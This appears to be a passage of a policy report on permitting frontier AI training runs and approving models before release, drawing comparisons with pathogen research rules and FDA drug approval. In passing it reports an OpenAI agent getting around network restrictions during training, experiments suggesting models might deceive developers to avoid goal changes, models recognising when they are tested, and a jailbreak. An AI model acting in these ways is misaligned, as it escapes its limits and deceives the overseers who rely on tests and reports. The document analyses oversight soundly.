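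A project counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research if experts would expect a banned outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". They can disregard outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The government may fund such a project only after an independent federal body has reviewed it and made a recommendation. The investigator and a committee at the institution prepare a full assessment of risks and benefits and a plan to prevent the banned outcome. The review body should respond within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 for urgent cases such as a declared public health emergency.

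Investigators classify their own projects first, so they could avoid review by saying that a project is harmless. To discourage this, the U.S. Government policy requires a written attestation from the investigator and certification by the institution. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative attestations each year. Institutions and scientists that break the rules can lose their current funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

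If a project turns out to be possibly dangerous gain-of-function research, the policy also requires the investigator to stop immediately and tell the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. Failing to recognize the problem can itself lead to penalties.

Privately funded research remains a large gap. Institutions that receive federal life sciences money must check all their research and report risky privately funded projects to the government every year, which would make it harder to repeat the Boston University dispute over who paid for the research. Institutions without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to do something similar. Banning all such research would take further legislation, as the policy itself acknowledges (Jones Day, 2026).

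The policy doesn't prohibit purely computational work either, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. A federally funded laboratory could train a model to design new viruses without asking the review body, though it would need to consult the policy before making any of those viruses.

The new system was not yet running when the government announced it. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant recipients dated July 28, said that paused projects would stay paused until agencies had issued detailed guidance and set up the review body. Agencies had 90 days from July 20 to set up the body and 120 days, until mid-November, to issue the guidance.

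### From notification to permission

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that governments move toward training permits in steps. At first, a company would only have to tell the government about a planned frontier run. As models became more capable, it would also have to submit a risk assessment. Eventually, a regulator would have to approve the run, as happens with "certain high-risk biological experiments or rocket launches". The regulator would not let the run go ahead unless it was confident that the risks were low enough.

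The comparison with biology works best for restricted experiments, where a federal official decides. In ordinary IBC review, a committee of the institution that wants to do the research makes most of the decisions. The AI equivalent would be a company safety board with a couple of outside members. The board would know the work well, but a company that had reserved a billion dollars' worth of computing for a run would press the board hard to approve it.

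Belfield expected the burden to be modest. A frontier run takes months and follows a lot of internal planning, so the company would already have assessed many of the risks. He also thought only a few companies could do such runs, each only once or twice a year. A small expert agency could probably handle the applications. But he made the estimate in September 2024, assuming progress would keep coming mainly from larger runs. If companies also need permission for major rounds of reinforcement learning, each might apply many times a year.

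Belfield would enforce oversight by controlling access to chips. Leading AI companies depend on huge concentrations of advanced chips, and a government could refuse to let a company accumulate them unless it accepted oversight. NIH can threaten to withhold grants, but these companies don't depend on grants. Withholding chips would work better against a newcomer than against a company that already had them, so a law would still need ordinary penalties.

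The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill in 2024 that would have skipped the gradual steps and required developers of the most powerful systems to get a permit from a new federal agency before training them. Congress did not pass it.

In September 2026 OpenAI said that safety cases should come before further frontier reinforcement learning runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated activity is acceptably safe. Nuclear power plant operators prepare them, and Belfield suggested that AI developers could submit one before each run. Because OpenAI's statement is a company position rather than a legal permit, OpenAI could start a run after writing a weak safety case, or change its position. The statement does make it harder for OpenAI to argue that a useful safety case can't be written before training.

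### What an applicant could show

Suppose the hypothetical company applies to use 100,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and the run uses 40 percent of that capacity, it would total about 3.1 × 10^26 operations, passing 10^26 on day 29. Officials could check the estimate against the company's chip purchases and electricity contracts, and later check whether the run had stayed within it.

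The application would also describe what the company expects the model to be able to do. The company might predict scores on programming tests and estimate how much the model could help somebody attack a power grid or make a biological weapon. These predictions are much harder to check than the chip count.

The company could also show how it protects the model's weights, including who can copy them, how it would detect a theft and whether outside experts have tried to break in. The research organization RAND has defined five levels of security, and Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Officials could require a higher level for a run likely to produce a more dangerous model, much as an IBC requires more containment for a more dangerous microbe.

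The company would also have to contain the model. In reinforcement learning, a model may run programs and use tools, so it can cause trouble before training is over, as an OpenAI agent did in September 2026 when it got around network restrictions. An application should explain what the model can access during training and who is monitoring it.

Last, the company would say when it planned to test the model and what results would make it stop training. For example, it could agree to stop if a checkpoint can break into a well-defended computer network without human help, and not to resume until officials agree. This is better than a vague promise to stop "if serious risks emerge", which would leave the decision to the managers who most wanted to finish.

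With all this in hand, a regulator could approve the run, refuse it, or approve it up to a smaller size.

### The trouble with capability forecasts

The forecast would be the weakest part of the application. Scaling laws predict cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The simplest scaling law is L = a + bC^−k, where L is the loss, C is the amount of computation, and researchers estimate a, b and k from smaller runs. Each increase in computation brings the loss a little closer to a, its lower limit.

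A regulator can learn very little from the formula even if it is accurate. Loss is a logarithmic measure, so a fall from 2.0 to 1.9 means that the probability the model gives to the correct next piece of text rises from roughly 13.5 percent to 15 percent. Nobody can tell from those figures whether the model will be able to find a serious flaw in banking software.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* points out that loss correlates fairly well with useful abilities, and companies have relied on this correlation when deciding to spend huge sums. However, models have sometimes shown abilities that nobody predicted. Investors can tolerate these surprises because an unexpected skill is usually a bonus, but they are a safety regulator's main concern.

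Reinforcement learning makes prediction harder still, because the formula above describes ordinary pretraining and a company can direct reinforcement learning at particular skills. Forecasts also have to account for the extra thinking time users may give a reasoning model. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper on how statutes should identify the most advanced models, expects that some of a frontier model's capabilities won't be immediately knowable even after development.

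A regulator could plan for the pessimistic end of the forecast. Biosafety committees do something like this when they assume a transplanted gene will keep working. An AI regulator might assume a new model will have every dangerous ability of the best existing model, plus some improvement, and set security requirements accordingly. If tests later showed the model was safer than assumed, the company could ask for looser requirements. NIH likewise suggests that researchers working with gene drives, which spread an inherited trait through a population, consider stricter containment until they have the data to justify relaxing it.

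This works well for security but badly for refusals. If officials refused every run whose worst plausible outcome was terrible, they might never approve a frontier run. If they refused only when experts thought that outcome fairly likely, they would have to rely on experts who disagree strongly about its likelihood. A permit based on a forecast alone is probably best at stopping runs with obviously inadequate precautions.

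### Permission in stages

Checkpoints would let the regulator rely less on the original forecast. It could authorize the first 10^26 operations and require the company to test the model before continuing. The next forecast would then be based on tests of the partly trained model and cover a shorter stretch of training. If the model was already much better at hacking than the company had predicted, the regulator could refuse the next stage or demand better security first.

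At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, pausing a training run on 100,000 chips would cost $4.8 million a day, or about $67 million for a two-week review. The company could use the chips for something else, but it would still lose time to competitors. Officials might instead let training continue while they studied the results, with a power to stop it. That would be cheaper, but if a dangerous ability appeared during the review, the model would keep improving until officials reacted.

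Tests on a checkpoint can also mislead. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that dangerous properties are likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to identify. A model that has finished pretraining but not reinforcement learning may do poorly at long tasks because it hasn't yet learned to use what it knows. It could therefore pass a test after pretraining and become much better at hacking a few weeks later. The regulator would also need to test during reinforcement learning, and testers might have to give the checkpoint some extra training to find out what it could soon do.

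Some early experiments suggest that advanced models might deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed, though researchers dispute how far the findings apply to real use. If models do behave this way, a good result at a checkpoint would be weaker evidence of safety.

A permit can require tests on fixed dates, whether or not anyone at the company is worried. This is an advantage over the duty to halt in pathogen research, which relies on the investigator to notice that something has gone wrong.

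If officials refuse the next stage, the company still has the checkpoint and could copy it, use it internally or hand it to a subsidiary abroad. The permit would need terms for storing and using everything the run had produced so far, including after the permit ended.

### Which runs need a permit

Most AI rules use a compute threshold to determine which runs or models are large enough to be covered. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set its interim threshold at 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies above the threshold had to report to the government but didn't have to wait for permission. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

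A company must get a permit before training begins, so the law can't use test results to decide who needs one. It can use compute, which the company can estimate in advance. But *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. As researchers find more efficient methods, dangerous models may need less compute than the threshold. As prices fall, more ordinary companies will need permits because they can afford runs above it.

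Successive versions of California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, tried to fix different problems with a compute threshold. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would also have caught more efficient models, because it covered any model that would probably match the 2024 performance of a model trained with that much compute. The final version dropped the performance test and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million, which was meant to exempt cheaper models.

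The second problem matters more for permits than for reports, since every company above the threshold would have to wait for an answer. But if a dangerous run falls below the threshold, no official sees the plan. A low threshold for notification and a higher one for permission would reduce both problems. The NIH categories already combine approval and notification in this way.

OpenAI's o1-mini shows how easily a capable model can fall below the compute threshold. It was released in September 2024, shortly before the veto of SB 1047. It was far smaller than o1, but reinforcement learning had taught it to reason, and it beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan say SB 1047 almost certainly wouldn't have covered it, because a small model needs much less computation to train, but they can't be sure because OpenAI hasn't published the figure. A few months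 later OpenAI released o3-mini, which matched the full-sized o1 in both fields and probably also stayed below 10^26 operations.

The performance test in the May 2024 version might have covered o1-mini. But that test depended on what a developer could "reasonably" expect from benchmarks of general performance, and o1-mini was strongest in particular subjects. A company applying for a permit would also have had to predict the result before training, which raises the forecasting problem again.

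### What counts as training

Even with a numerical threshold, people can disagree about what to count. Suppose a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The hardware fails, and repeating the lost work takes another 1 × 10^25. The company also has an older model write practice problems and solutions for the new one, which uses 1.2 × 10^25. Pretraining and reinforcement learning together come to 8.5 × 10^25 operations, and the repeated work brings the total to 9.5 × 10^25. The total exceeds the threshold, at 1.07 × 10^26, only if the law also counts the computation used to produce the synthetic data.

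Repeated work doesn't make the model any more capable, so counting it seems pointless. Synthetic data can make a model much more capable, but the company may use the same data for several models, and counting all of it each time would exaggerate the size of every run. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a similar question about a new training technique that uses a lot of computation and achieves nothing.

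They also describe harder cases. A future model might keep learning while customers use it, and if all of that counted as training, almost any popular model could eventually cross the threshold. A company might also use a large, regulated model to discover a much more efficient design, then train a powerful successor with far less computation. It isn't obvious whether the origin of its design should be enough to require a permit for the successor, especially if human researchers did some of the work.

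A legislature could answer all of these questions, as legislatures have answered equally tedious ones in tax law. But states might answer them differently, and companies would have a reason to plan their training around the answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that officials would then spend their time auditing companies just below the threshold without improving safety. They see this as a reason to regulate companies instead.

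### Splitting a project into smaller runs

A company that wanted to avoid a permit could also split the training into separate runs. It might pretrain a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and declare the run finished. A month later it could give the same model another 5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning and call this a new project. Neither run would reach 10^26, but together they would use 1.4 × 10^26.

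The final version of SB 1047 had a separate test for fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model. It applied when a developer used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, to fine-tune a model that was itself covered. The second run in this example is big enough, but the original model was not covered because it had stayed just below the threshold. The outcome would depend on whether a court added the two runs together under the main test.

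The EU's law is better on this point because it refers to the "cumulative" computation used to train a model. A regulator could follow it by counting all the training that contributed to a set of weights, regardless of who did it or when. Adding up computation across different models would be harder. A company could train several mid-sized models, use each to generate data in one subject, and then train a final model on the results. Most of the final model's ability might come from the other models, even though it shares none of their weights.

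Officials could notice any of this only if they knew about runs below the permit threshold. Companies could report every run above, for example, 10^25 operations and state which earlier models and data it used, but a dishonest company might leave runs out. Belfield describes a possible check in which auditors send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an unreported run. The auditors learn nothing about the content of the computation, which protects trade secrets but also means that the check could show that chips were in use, but not that two runs belonged to the same project.

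The regulator could instead issue one permit for a whole project, covering pretraining, reinforcement learning and the models that produce its data. The company would gain nothing by splitting the project, and would need new permission only when it wanted to depart from the plan. But it would have to describe reinforcement learning that it might not start for another year, with methods it hadn't invented yet. Officials would have to either accept a vague plan or ask for the details later, which would mean reviewing the runs one by one again.

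## Approving the finished model

Under model approval, officials wait until the model exists and can then test it, whereas officials who review a planned training run have to rely on forecasts. The usual comparison is with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which examines a drug and the evidence about it before anyone may sell it.

### How a company gets a drug approved

Suppose a company has developed a pill to prevent migraines and already has the separate clearance it needed to test the pill on people. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, it still can't sell the pill across state lines until the FDA approves its new drug application. The company has to state exactly what the pill is for, such as preventing migraines in adults who take one a day, and the FDA judges whether the pill is safe and effective for that use.

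The law requires "substantial evidence" that the drug works, defined as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. In a typical late-stage trial, researchers might randomly assign 1,000 patients to the pill or a placebo and count their migraines for several months. They decide in advance what to measure so they can't pick the most flattering result afterward. The FDA has traditionally expected two such trials, though since 1997 the law has let it accept one if other evidence confirms the result. The company also submits its animal studies and describes how it makes the pill, and inspectors may visit the factory.

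The company bears the burden of proof. The FDA must refuse the application if the company hasn't done adequate tests to show that the drug is safe, or if it lacks substantial evidence that the drug works. If the trials hinted at liver damage but were too small to settle the matter, the FDA could refuse for that reason alone, without having to prove that the drug is dangerous.

The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether an application is complete enough to review. For a drug with a new active ingredient, it then aims to decide within 10 months, or 6 if the drug would significantly improve on existing treatments. If the FDA misses its target, the company still can't sell the drug.

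Under a 1938 law, a new drug application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was inadequate and repeatedly sent the application back as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. By the time the company gave up in March 1962, doctors in other countries had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects in thousands of children. Later that year, Congress changed the law so that a new drug needs the FDA's approval. The American AI Security Act would let a developer deploy a model if the government missed its deadline, as the 1938 law did for drugs.

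An approved drug comes with a label, a document for doctors that lists the drug's approved uses, doses, side effects and warnings. Doctors may prescribe the drug for other uses, because the FDA doesn't regulate the practice of medicine, but the company generally can't promote it for them. To add a use to the label, the company has to submit new evidence to the FDA.

The company must also keep watching for problems. It has 15 days to report any side effect that is both serious and missing from the label, and it sends regular summaries of the rest. The FDA can order further studies or a new warning. It can also withdraw approval, normally after offering the company a hearing. The health secretary can suspend approval immediately if the drug is an imminent hazard to the public.

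### Problems that appear after approval

These later duties matter because trials miss many safety problems. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, JAMA, 2017) examined all 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. The study followed them until February 2017, for a median of 11.7 years, and counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a label) and FDA safety announcements.

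The researchers found 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 announcements. These 123 events affected 71 of the products, or 32 percent. Among the affected products, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

The study shows that a demanding review, backed by human trials, regularly leaves serious risks to be discovered later. It doesn't show that the FDA should have refused a third of the products, because the agency withdrew only three, and a drug with a new warning may still do far more good than harm. The study also can't show how many of the problems a longer review would have caught.

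Drug trials can miss rare side effects. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 5,000, there is about an 82 percent chance that a trial giving it to 1,000 people will produce no cases. If a million people take the drug, about 200 will be seriously harmed.

Downing and colleagues also found more safety events among drugs that the FDA had approved close to its deadline. Perhaps hurried reviewers miss problems, or perhaps difficult applications take longer to review and involve drugs with more hidden problems. The first explanation would count against AI proposals that give officials only 30 days.

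### A bill with tests but no approval

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, whose 2023 framework proposed licenses, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would create a testing program in the Department of Energy. Developers of advanced AI systems would have to participate and, on request, hand over information that could include their code, training data and weights.

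According to the text on congress.wiki, the bill would make it unlawful to deploy an advanced system without being "in compliance with subsection (a)". Subsection (a) contains only the duties to participate and to hand over information, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had failed every test. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* refers to "pre-market approvals" in the Energy Department, which overstates what the bill requires.

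The department might be able to use the word "participate" to delay a release, but not to refuse it. If a developer released a model halfway through the tests, officials could argue that the developer hadn't really participated. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, or $365 million for a full year, which one of the largest companies might decide to pay.

The program would mainly produce information. The department would also have to propose a permanent system of federal oversight to Congress, which might then choose to require approval. An earlier bill would have required approval without this intermediate step. According to AGORA's summary, *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), that bill would have set up a federal office to review models for national security risks and banned the deployment of risky ones. It never became law.

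Calls for "mandatory testing" are ambiguous in the same way, because a duty to be tested doesn't determine what happens after a bad result. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that in June 2026 OpenAI asked for mandatory tests of the most powerful models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's main AI testing body. The Decoder suspects a business motive, since mandatory reviews would favor large, well-funded companies.

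### Filing in China

China has the most developed working system for checking generative AI before release. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if their public service could shape public opinion or mobilize people. Officials interpret this condition broadly enough to cover ordinary chatbots.

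In practice, a company that wants to offer its own large model to the public submits documents and test results to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China, and national officials review them too. The officials may test the model themselves and ask for changes. The company normally waits for its filing number before it launches, so refusal is possible even though the law doesn't call the process a license. On paper, the process looks like notification, because *bei'an*, the Chinese word for filing, usually means putting something on record, and the older algorithm rules, to which the measures refer, let a provider file up to 10 working days after starting a service. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing process.

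A 2024 technical standard sets out what a company has to demonstrate. The company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including political subversion, discrimination and the leaking of trade secrets. Testers put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample that it ought to answer, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything.

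Clear numbers like these help applicants, but a model could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. That may be tolerable if the answers are rude or inaccurate, but not if one of them contains workable instructions for making a nerve agent. Much of the test also concerns political speech, and a democratic government couldn't copy that part.

The measures don't apply to a company that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer can therefore train a model and use it internally without filing.

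### India's two-week permission rule

India also briefly called for developers to get government permission. On March 1, 2024, its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent an advisory to online platforms. Under the advisory, anyone making an "under-testing" or unreliable AI model available to Indian users would need the "explicit permission of the Government of India" and would have to label the model's output as possibly unreliable.

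The advisory didn't explain how to apply, which officials would decide or what they would look for. Every large language model is unreliable to some degree, so the requirement could have covered all of them. Startups and investors protested, and within days a minister said the advisory was aimed at large platforms, not startups. Lawyers also doubted that an advisory could create such a duty.

On March 15 the ministry replaced the advisory with one that kept the labeling requirement but dropped the permission requirement. For the previous two weeks it could formally have refused permission, but without a test or procedure it would have struggled to justify a refusal.

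### The White House debate over an "FDA for AI"

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. The Trump administration, which had until then largely left AI developers alone, began to consider reviewing models before release.

Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026) cited a New York Times report that officials would check new models against safety standards, following Britain's approach. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, pointed out that the review would not necessarily let officials block a release. She objected that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight, and that a working group designed partly by AI companies wouldn't be independent.

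On May 6 Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, went much further, saying in an interview that future models that might create vulnerabilities should be released only after being "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Federal News Network, *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*, 2026). Taken literally, this would have put the burden of proof on the developer and let officials refuse a model. But the administration was thinking mainly about hacking. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) describes the goal as protecting business and government networks, which is much narrower than safety in general.

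An early, unsigned draft of the executive order would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. By late May, the draft made the review voluntary. It gave the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). President Trump postponed the signing at the last moment because he had doubts about the policy.

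The order he signed on June 2 cut the 90 days to 30. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, though news reports often describe them as the 30 days before the later public release.

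Under Trump's AI cybersecurity order, officials can advise developers that choose to take part, but they can't refuse a model. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, notes that the order still builds "significant institutional architecture". If Congress later required approval, the benchmark and the reviewers would already be in place.

The order's disclaimer about mandatory licensing covers only the section on frontier models, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers. Before the month was over, the Commerce Department had used one of those powers. It ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign access to two released models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security and a reported jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). Anthropic had to take both models offline for more than two weeks, according to *White House to host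 meeting on new AI review regime* (2026). Around the same time, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model and made major changes to it at the government's request. So in June the government could in practice stop a model, even though neither company had been required to get permission first.

On July 3 Sriram Krishnan, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, rejected formal approval, telling the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI." He said that an agency requiring "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out" would slow progress (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026). This can't have reassured the companies much a few weeks after the government's two interventions, because although they had avoided the legal work and paperwork of formal approval, they had nowhere obvious to appeal.

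Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported another plan, for an independent AI regulator that would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission. It would be patterned on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokerage firms. According to PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026), sources said the plan was meant to satisfy Wall Street firms worried about hacking and technology companies that found the government inconsistent. The White House chief of staff was still reviewing the plan, so it gave nobody the power to refuse approval.

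FINRA is an odd template for approving AI products. A brokerage generally has to join FINRA before it can deal with the public, and FINRA can turn it down, so a body that closely copied FINRA would license AI companies. If the administration also wanted the new body to decide on each model, it would have to give that body a power more like the FDA's.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by August 3, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and met with companies about it the next day. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The administration still had not published the framework as of September 10, according to CBS News (2026).

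Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether officials had found a way to refuse a model. The order behind the framework gave officials no power to do so, but a company might reasonably worry about ignoring "voluntary" advice from a government that had just forced a competitor to take two models offline.

Secrecy also helps some companies more than others. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big developers got to read the framework, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. An AI regulator may have good reasons to hide the exact test questions, since companies could train their models to pass them, but it could publish the rest of the procedure. The FDA similarly publishes its standards and many of its reviews while protecting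 trade secrets.

Another objection is that the NSA is the wrong reviewer. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal* argues that a model hasn't passed a safety review just because an intelligence agency evaluated it in secret. The public still doesn't learn what the model can do. The NSA also has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking, so it might not want that capability removed.

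Several later steps didn't add a power to refuse either. On September 29 six companies signed a White House accord promising risk assessments and outside reviews, but El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* says it seems to have no legal force. The task force that Trump announced the following week has 120 days to make recommendations and is considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December the task force and the companies agreed that each company would hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by January 31, 2027. An auditor could advise a board against releasing a model, but the board could ignore that advice.

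### Approval returns in Congress

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which was before Congress by early December, would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and require developers of advanced models to get its approval before release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe this as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". ARI has described the administration's behavior similarly. If they are right, the bill's biggest change would be to give developers a legal process instead of private negotiations with the White House.

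Two related proposals, the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act, would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but Hashim and colleagues single out MONITOR as a full licensing regime. This report classifies MONITOR as model approval. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed AI charter, which she hasn't yet introduced as a bill, has a similar requirement. High-risk systems would have to be shown to be safe in tests at isolated government facilities, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

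None of this is likely to become law soon. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Democrats won both chambers in November, with a 56-44 Senate majority. However, Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation and could veto a bill. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs to pass the Senate, but that the 67 senators and 290 representatives needed to override a veto would be hard to find.

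### What officials can learn from a finished model

Testing a finished model gives much better evidence of what it can do than a forecast does. Testers can ask it to break into a simulated company network or plan the production of a toxin, and see how far it gets. They can switch off its safeguards to learn what someone who stole it could do, or give it extra training to bring out skills that ordinary questions don't reveal. They can also record a digital fingerprint of the weights and check later that the model on sale is the one they tested.

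Regulators would need staff and equipment to evaluate finished models. Hatheway points out that private companies own nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power, and that most of the researchers capable of evaluating frontier models work for the companies that build them. MeriTalk reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer, who sponsored the American AI Security Act, argues that outside testing groups can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. That is a fair point about classified threats, but it doesn't show that the government has the capacity either.

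Officials would also need to decide what evidence is enough for approval. Drug trials can compare patients who took the drug with patients who didn't, but there is no equally accepted way to show that a model won't help somebody cause a catastrophe. If the law copied the FDA's burden of proof before such a method existed, a strict regulator would have to refuse every advanced model, and a lenient one would have to accept whatever evidence developers had.

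### The missing intended use

The FDA can weigh a drug's benefits against its risks because it knows what the drug is for. Severe nausea may be acceptable in a cancer treatment but not in a headache pill. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, since it might help a student with an essay and a programmer with a database. A label listing every approved use would be mostly out of date within weeks, and one that said "general assistance" wouldn't limit how the model could be used.

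Like a regulator approving a model, the FDA approves drugs without knowing everything people will do with them, because doctors can prescribe them for unapproved uses. But a doctor with years of training normally decides whether a patient gets the drug, whereas anybody can open a chatbot account.

Supporters of model approval can reply that officials could look only for abilities that might cause severe harm, whatever the developer intends the model for, and wouldn't need to judge every use. Reviewers under the American AI Security Act would do roughly this, looking for serious cyber threats and for help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

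Deciding approval by what a model can do works reasonably well for an ability with few legitimate uses, such as giving step-by-step help with a nerve agent. It works badly for hacking, because a bank can use the same skill to find holes in its own network that a criminal would use to break in. A regulator that refused every model with strong hacking skills would also deprive defenders of those models, while approving them all would mean relying on the good intentions of every customer.

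### Approval with limited access

A better answer is to approve a model only for certain users under certain conditions. The FDA does this with a few dangerous drugs. In 1998 it approved thalidomide, which Kelsey had held back, to treat a painful complication of leprosy, but only with strict controls. Doctors and pharmacies must now be certified, and women who could become pregnant must take regular pregnancy tests. Patients get a useful medicine, and the controls target the birth defects that made it notorious.

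Officials could similarly approve a model with strong hacking skills only for customers who had proved their identity and had a defensive reason to use it. The general public might get a version that refused requests for help with hacking. Other conditions could require the developer to keep the weights on its own servers, monitor use and cut off anybody who misused the model. Anthropic did some of this voluntarily when it gave Mythos to selected partners to strengthen their defenses. Under the June order, trusted partners would get early access for the same purpose.

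A developer that published the weights couldn't meet these conditions, so approving a dangerous model only for limited access would amount to banning its open release. Open-source developers would object, and their objection would be partly justified if the regulator also applied the conditions to models that weren't very dangerous.

Even when a model runs on a company's own servers, the conditions of approval are only as effective as its safeguards. People may get past those safeguards, as in the reported jailbreak that led to the Commerce Department's order in June. Enforcing the conditions is harder than refusing to hand over pills at a pharmacy, because the model has to recognize harmful requests that have been carefully disguised as harmless.

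Officials would also gain power over who gets the best technology. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that government involvement in choosing partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic was already suing the government for labeling it a supply chain risk. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce this danger, and would be easier to provide in a law than in an unpublished framework.

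### Tests and ordinary use

A model may also do things in public use that it didn't do in testing. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one conversation out of a million. Testers who hold 20,000 conversations with it have only about a 2 percent chance of seeing the problem. If the public then has 100 million conversations with it a day, the problem will occur about 100 times a day.

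This is the same problem as the rare side effect, made worse by attackers who keep looking for weaknesses after the review. Unlike a drug, a model might also recognize that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave several frontier models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to tell which were which. On a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect judgment gets 1, the best model scored 0.83 and human judges scored 0.92. The study doesn't show that the models behaved better when they recognized a test, but a model that could recognize one might, and officials would then base their approval on better behavior than the model would show in real use.

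Testers can make their tests more realistic, for example by using records of real work. They can also look at what a model does when its developer uses it, if the developer shares the records, but neither method would catch everything.

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, therefore wants lawmakers to combine tests before release with reports of harm afterward, much as drug companies report side effects. Biometric Update points out that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no standing system for such reports. An AI regulator would have one advantage over the FDA, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can restrict it for everybody within hours, while a drug company has to recover its pills from pharmacies and patients. Approval is easier to defend as a first check on a model if officials will keep receiving reports of harm and can change the conditions later.

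### The months before release

The most serious weakness of release approval is that, as Anderljung and colleagues warned, it may come too late. A model may be harmful even before release, whereas an unapproved drug in a company's freezer is nearly harmless. The June order, the American AI Security Act and the Chinese measures do not cover internal use.

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition of other groups asked the Senate to require more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". That requirement would still not cover training.

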